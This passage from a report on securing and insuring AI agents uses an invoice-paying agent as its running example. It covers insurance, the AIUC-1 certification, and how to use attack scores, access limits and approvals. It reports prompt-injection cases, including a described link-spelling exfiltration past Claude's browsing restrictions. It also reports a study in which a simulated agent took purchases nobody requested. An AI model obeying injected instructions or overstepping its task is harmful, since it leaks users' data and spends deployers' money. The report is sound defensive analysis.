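It should also check how the policy counts losses. Suppose one fraudster gets the agent to pay 30 forged invoices of $10,000 each, and the company bears the first $25,000 of each loss. If the payments count as one loss, the insurer owes $275,000, up to the policy's limit. If they count as 30 losses, each is too small to claim and the insurer owes nothing. Trout and colleagues note that courts have long struggled with clauses on how to count losses. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers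 was one event or two.

### The AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents, connects security testing directly to insurance. Security executive Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls, covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society. AIUC tests the agent every quarter, and an outside firm audits the vendor every year. One control especially relevant to the invoice agent, described in CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, requires outside experts to test at least every three months whether an agent's tools can take unauthorised actions.

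According to Schellman, the first accredited auditor, AIUC helps the vendor fix any gaps and then tests the agent for weaknesses such as prompt injection and data leaks, and Schellman does the audit. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, says auditors examine the agent's production code, settings and logs. Britain's national standards body also offers a certification, BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The tests and audits go well beyond a questionnaire. AIUC updates the standard every quarter.

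ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents for work such as customer support, was the first company to announce a policy based on the certificate. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The announcement doesn't include how many tests the agents failed, the insurer's name, or the policy's limit or exclusions, so outsiders can't tell how the results affected the price. ElevenLabs also says that an agent built on its platform is up to 75% of the way to certification, so a customer's agent still needs its own certificate.

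Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The vendor also picks its auditor and decides which agent to put forward. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses.

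That is a better incentive than most raters have, but its strength depends on how much of each claim AIUC pays rather than other insurers. Timing also weakens the incentive, because AIUC gains a customer as soon as it certifies an agent, while the claims that would expose a bad certificate could take years to arrive.

### Would insurers make agents safer?

AIUC's co-founder, Rune Kvist, believes insurance will improve AI agents as it improved houses and cars. In an interview with Fortune (2025), he cited Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, insurers' crash tests and Underwriters Laboratories. Property insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because electricity was causing new kinds of fire. The laboratory wrote safety standards and tested products against them. Its mark became practically required to get insurance, and building codes later required products certified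 by approved laboratories.

Trout and colleagues give a modern example. In 1996 Underwriters Laboratories introduced a standard for devices that cut the power when they detect dangerous sparking, and the US electrical code made it a requirement in 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. The devices probably prevented some fires, but wiring and appliances also changed in many other ways, so the totals can't show how many.

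The comparison is limited because an agent, unlike a toaster, can change after it passes the test, and attackers, unlike fires, look for hazards that the standard left out. Kvist also observed that Toyota doesn't do its own crash testing. But insurers fund the American crash-test institute, whereas a vendor seeking AIUC-1 chooses its auditor, so the crash-test precedent is a better argument for insurers to jointly fund tests of agents.

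Cyber insurance is a closer comparison because it also covers deliberate attacks on technology that keeps changing. For years, cyber insurers relied heavily on annual questionnaires. Applicants often answered them wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, and even correct answers went out of date. Trout and colleagues argue that competition also made insurers slow to require basics such as a second login step, because an insurer that demanded better security could lose customers to one that didn't. A surge in ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, then drove premiums up sharply in 2020 and 2021.

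Scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers have reduced harm by improving security. Insurance can even encourage crime, for instance if ransomware gangs prefer victims whose insurers will pay. This effect should be weaker for forged invoices, because the thief gets the money whether or not the company has insurance.

Trout and colleagues are more optimistic. They point to loss ratios, the share of premium income that insurers spend on claims. Among the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups, the gap between the best and worst quartiles grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. Trout and colleagues see this as a sign that careful insurers had fewer and smaller claims during the ransomware surge.

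But sorting insurers by their results will produce a gap even if they are all equally careful. Suppose 20 identical insurers each expect four large claims a year, and each claim costs 15% of an insurer's annual premiums. In a typical year, luck alone would put the loss ratios of the best five and the worst five about 70 points apart. The evidence would be better if the same insurers stayed near the top year after year. Trout and colleagues name two insurers, Corvus and Beazley, that combine low loss ratios with help for customers on security. But an insurer can also have a low loss ratio because it charges more or covers less.

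They also cite a survey of German businesses in which losses at insured companies rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. This is more relevant because it measures losses instead of insurers' profits. But insurers may have dropped their riskiest customers, which would slow the growth in insured losses without making any company safer. The survey and the British claims data on Cyber Essentials give some support to the idea that basic precautions reduce losses, but the evidence that insurers can get companies to adopt them is weaker.

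Insurers could try to price agent risk through discounts. According to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurers offer up to 25% off for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' reports. Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to reward the most reliable defences against prompt injection, such as designs that keep untrusted text from controlling what the agent does. On the $25,000 premium for the invoice agent, a 25% discount would save $6,250 a year. That could pay for a clerk to check new payees for a few hours a week, but it wouldn't persuade a vendor to redesign its agent unless many of its customers could get the same discount.

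## How should an organisation use a score when it buys and deploys an agent?

An organisation should use security scores to rule out weak agents, then set the chosen agent's access according to the damage it could do. It should not remove a payment limit or stop requiring approval just because the agent has a very good score.

### The case for and against using scores now

The best argument for using today's scores is that buyers have to choose an agent anyway. A company that ignores the scores will choose on price, reputation or a sales demonstration, which reveal little about how often an agent acts on a forged invoice. Even a small test can detect a large difference. If attacks succeed 2% of the time on one agent and 20% of the time on another, a test with 50 attacks on each will rank them correctly more than 99% of the time.

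Published comparisons also put pressure on vendors to improve security. Customers can't see resistance to attack in a demonstration, so a vendor that improves it needs another way to show the result. When Anthropic published a test in which attacks succeeded on OpenAI's Codex but never on Claude Code in Auto Mode, OpenAI gained a commercial reason to make Codex more resistant, whatever the test's flaws.

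The best argument against using scores is that they create false confidence. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) says that catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security. Willison has since said the same of 99%, because attackers will look for the 1% that works. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with US, Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies, warns that small changes in wording can alter test results and that tests only partly reflect real use.

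A cut-off makes this worse, because it encourages vendors that narrowly fail to prepare for the test and gives those that narrowly pass no reason to improve.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different decisions. A rough score is better than none when a company is choosing between two agents, because it will end up with one of them anyway. Today's scores are rarely good enough to justify removing a safeguard, since the company can keep it instead.

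### A worked purchase

Suppose a company is choosing between two invoice agents and expects to receive 200 forged invoices a year. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 200 | 200 |
| Attack success rate | 1% | 5% |
| Loss per successful attack | $50,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $100,000 | $20,000 |

Agent B has the worse score but the lower expected losses, because software outside its model stops it from paying any supplier more than $2,000 a month without a person's approval. The limit has to apply to the monthly total, because otherwise an attacker could use one forged invoice to request 25 payments of $2,000.

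The company doesn't need to know Agent B's success rate precisely, since B stays cheaper until the rate reaches 25%. The limit also reduces the loss if the test missed an attack. If an attacker found a message that always worked and put it in all 200 invoices, the company would lose $10 million with Agent A and at most $400,000 with Agent B.

The comparison should include the work that restrictions create. If the limit sends 3,000 genuine invoices a year to a clerk who spends five minutes on each, the extra work takes 250 hours a year. At $40 an hour, this adds $10,000 to the cost of Agent B, which is still much cheaper than Agent A.

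The score becomes useful again once both agents have the same access. If the company can put the same limit on Agent A, A's expected loss falls to $4,000, and A is the better choice by $16,000 a year. With no limit on either agent, the gap would be $400,000. Limiting access therefore makes a mistake about the score much less expensive. But if the company then lifts the limit because Agent A scored well, its expected loss returns to $100,000.

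### Limiting what the agent can reach

A company could base a deployment rule on a score, for instance by letting an agent make payments without approval if its attack success rate is below 2%. It could instead limit the agent's access so that it can pay only approved accounts. The score-based rule depends on testers having tried the right attacks, and a model update can make the score obsolete. Ordinary software can enforce the access limit whatever the model does.

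Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies this to every action. The model can only propose a payment, and separate software checks the proposal against rules written in advance. In the paper's sample banking policy, the recipient must appear in a source that the policy's author trusts, so an account number found only in an untrusted document fails the check. If the proposal passes, the agent gets a permit that covers one payment and expires after 30 seconds.

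An invoice agent takes almost every account number from an invoice, so the company would need to use its own supplier list as the trusted source. The agent could then pay a supplier's usual account but not a new one given in a forged invoice.

On AgentDojo, these checks cut the attack success rate from 33.23% to zero for GPT-5.4 and from 45.63% to 5.09% for GPT-4o. Some of the remaining attacks worked because the rules left out a detail that mattered, so a company that writes careless rules will get less protection. Suresh and Gao haven't yet tested the system against adaptive attackers.

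Isolation limits what a hijacked agent can reach. A company can run the agent in a container, a sealed-off environment on a computer, and allow it to connect only to the addresses it needs. Willison (2026) also endorses advice to keep passwords and access keys out of that environment. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends denying isolated agents write access to logs, which would keep a hijacked agent from erasing the evidence.

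An agent can cause harm while staying within a payment limit. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that, to keep working, tries to renew an expiring subscription to document-signing software. The vendor and the amount may be acceptable, but the renewal would commit the company to a contract that nobody asked for. OpenAI recommends requiring separate approval for new commitments.

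#### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

An agent has the lethal trifecta when it can access private data, reads untrusted content and has an outward channel. An attacker can then hide an instruction in the content to make the agent collect the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents the attack, and Willison thinks the outward channel is usually the easiest to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT does this by restricting outgoing network requests. It doesn't stop hostile instructions from reaching the model, and OpenAI's head of security acknowledges that it makes the product less useful.

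Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the principle from stolen data to harmful actions. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. An invoice agent that reads strangers' emails, sees the company's accounts and makes payments has all three. The company could remove any one of them:

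| Property removed | What the invoice agent could still do |
|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Pay invoices from a portal that only verified suppliers can use |
| Sensitive access | Read invoices and ask senders for missing details, without seeing the company's records or bank account |
| Ability to act | Compare invoices with the company's records and draft payments for a person to send |

The last arrangement is close to Microsoft's Payables Agent. The first arrangement would fail if a criminal took over a verified supplier's account. Meta also warns that its rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes and that people may approve actions without reading them.

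A company should test its access limits as well as the model, because the limits can have flaws too. Willison describes how Ayush Paul got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer, even though its browsing tool was supposed to open only certain web addresses. The tool could follow links on pages it had already opened, so Paul built pages with a link for each letter and had Claude spell out the information by choosing links. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw. Google's coding tool Antigravity had a list of permitted websites, but the default list included one where anybody can record the data that visitors send to it.

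The Australian Signals Directorate goes further and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out an agent that pays invoices. The advice seems too strict for a company that can cap each loss at $2,000, but it is reasonable for one that can't.

### When to ask a person

Approval works best when people don't have to give it often. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. The difference suggests that people do say no when a question seems worth their attention, although plans may also contain more to disagree with.

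*Oversight Has a Capacity*, a 2026 paper on reviewer fatigue, makes a similar point using a mathematical model rather than observations of real reviewers. Sending more actions to a reviewer can make a system less safe, because the reviewer tires and starts approving without checking.

Letting employees write their own rules may not help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study of 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised a simulated agent. The agent attempted seven actions nobody had requested, such as buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these attempts. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and blocked about 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they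 were asked about.

The agent in Yan's study was overeager, not hijacked, so people might respond differently to an attack. Still, the result gives a company's security staff a reason to set firm limits themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise wants system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when an action needs approval.

The wording of an approval request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and linked 31 of them to approval requests that showed a command without explaining its effect. An invoice agent's request should state the amount, the supplier and whether the account number is new.

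### How much usefulness do the safeguards cost?

Safeguards often reduce the number of ordinary tasks an agent completes, but by widely varying amounts. The table shows results on AgentDojo from four studies. The first two rows come from Suresh and Gao, and the next two from *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), which recalculated results for the benchmark's own defences. The fifth row comes from *SPA* (2026), which tested information-flow control, a method that tracks where data came from and keeps untrusted data out of sensitive actions. The last comes from *AutoDojo*, which tested a filter called PIGuard.

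| Safeguard | Attack success rate with it | Change in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Permission checks, GPT-5.4 | 0% | −7.2 points |
| Permission checks, GPT-4o | 5.1% | −3.1 points |
| Tool filter, GPT-4o | 6.5% | +2.6 points |
| Injection detector, GPT-4o | 7.9% | −25.0 points |
| Information-flow control | 0% | −24.0 points |
| PIGuard, DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 0% | −35.1 points |

*Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a cost of 8.6 points for limits on delegated authority when Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked interactively.

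A defence with a perfect security result can still be a poor choice. SPA's agents plan their actions first, and only four attacks succeeded against them without information-flow control. Turning that control on stopped those four but cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53% to 29%. No fixed attacks succeeded against the PIGuard filter, but when AutoDojo adapted its attacks to it, 8.2% succeeded overall and 13.2% in the simulated bank.

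The tool filter, which gives the agent only the tools its task seems to need, looks like the best trade-off in the table. The agent completed slightly more tasks with the filter, but this could be chance because the comparison used only 76 tasks. In the study by Sakib and colleagues, a tool filter cut task completion by more than half in the simulated bank. A buyer therefore has to measure how a filter affects task completion in its own work.

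### A procedure for buying and retesting

1. Use public scores to exclude clear outliers. An agent is a clear outlier if attacks succeed far more often on it than on its competitors in at least two recent tests that resemble the buyer's situation. For an invoice agent, those tests should hide instructions in documents. A poor result for refusing harmful requests from users says little about forged invoices.

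2. Treat close scores as ties, since rankings often change with the test. The buyer can choose between tied agents on price, usefulness and how tightly it can restrict each one. A product that lets the customer set a payment limit for each supplier is a safer choice than one that can only switch payments on or off.

3. Test the finalists in the buyer's own setting. The company can set up a test mailbox, a copy of its supplier list and a payment connection that moves no money. It should mix forged invoices with genuine ones and count how many of each the agent pays. Running the test with the access limits off shows how much depends on the model, and running it again with them on shows whether they hold.

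4. Set access by possible damage. OpenAI suggests identifying the most serious thing an agent can complete before another independent decision is required. The company should start with narrow access and widen it only when its own records support doing so.

5. Retest when the model, tools or instructions change. The company should keep its old test cases and add new attacks as it learns of them. Until the retest is finished, a person can go back to approving every payment.

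The buyer's own test matters because the design of the agent around a model can change how often attacks succeed. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models in two kinds of agent. Attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time on average in agents that decided what to do one step at a time, and 79.05% in agents that planned first.

The user's instructions also affect how often attacks succeed. In the simulated bank, AutoDojo's attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when users left the agent to decide what to do, but 13.9% of the time when they specified the task fully. If employees will tell the invoice agent to "deal with the inbox", the company should test it with that instruction.

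An agent that pays none of 60 forged invoices in a test could still have a true failure rate of about 5%, so the company should set the agent's access on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

Existing products already vary their controls by risk. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites and refuses some high-risk tasks. A company could set similar levels for its invoice agent, with limits that suit its own finances:

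| Action | Possible damage | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a payment | Wasted time | No approval |
| Pay an approved supplier up to $2,000 a month | Small loss | No approval |
| Pay an approved supplier more than that | Large loss | A person approves |
| Add a supplier or change an account number | Repeated theft | A person calls the supplier on a number already on file |
| Sign or renew a contract | Legal commitment | The agent can't do it |

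*AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports on an Amazon Web Services study that compares an agent's early period to probation for a new employee. The comparison is useful as long as the company remembers that the vendor can replace the model overnight, and that a year of good work by one model is weak evidence about its successor.

Tools need the same attention as models. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a company approves a connector that can only read data, and an update later lets it change data too. The company should block the new ability until someone has reviewed it.

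### What to put in the contract

Retesting depends on information and access that the vendor controls, so the contract should guarantee both. The vendor should give notice before it changes the model, tools, standing instructions, safeguards or default permissions. Thirty days' notice, with the old version still available, would match the US government's contract clause for major model versions. The contract can let the vendor fix an urgent security flaw immediately if it tells the customer the same day.

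The list should include default permissions because they can matter as much as the model. In Anthropic's comparison, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more than three times as often in one permission mode as in another. Anthropic announced Claude Code's new default only a week before it began rolling it out to individual and team customers, but promised to notify administrators at larger organisations before changing theirs.

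The contract should also let the customer, or a tester it hires, attack the product in a test account without breaking the terms of use. It should let the customer share the results with its insurer and other customers after giving the vendor time to fix any serious weakness.

Finally, the vendor should disclose the results of every security test of the version it is selling, in the detail a useful disclosure law would require. OpenAI's guide also suggests asking suppliers for past security audits and threat models. A vendor may have good reason to withhold details of an unfixed flaw, but it can still report how often attacks succeeded.

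These terms need a consequence, such as the right to leave without penalty if a new version does much worse on the customer's test. The threshold for "much worse" should allow for chance. Suppose the old version paid about 3% of forged invoices and the test uses 100 of them. If the contract lets the customer leave when the new version pays nine or more, a version as secure as the old one would trigger that right less than 1% of the time.

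Some vendors will refuse to disclose their results. The buyer should then set the agent's access as if it had no score, though a refusal doesn't prove that the product is weak.

### Coding agents that nobody bought

Contract terms don't help when employees adopt an agent that the organisation didn't buy. The head of the AI Risk Quadrant told Help Net Security that coding agents usually bypass purchasing checks. A programmer can sign up for one and connect it to the company's code the same afternoon.

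Slow approval makes this more common. Markovic describes an Amazon study, based on interviews with 154 executives, in which some teams stopped asking for permission when a two-week experiment had to wait a month for approval. A ban could have the same effect. Quick decisions on low-risk tools would give security staff a better idea of which agents people are using.

Users often choose what permissions these agents have. Anthropic says a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Two programmers can therefore use the same highly rated model and expose their employer to very different risks.

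Access rules still work because the organisation controls its own code, passwords and network. Willison recommends that any access keys a coding agent can see belong to test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief can do little with a stolen key. The organisation can also let agents propose changes to its software but require a person to approve each change before it reaches customers. If employees use Claude Code through a company account, administrators can set one permission mode for everybody.
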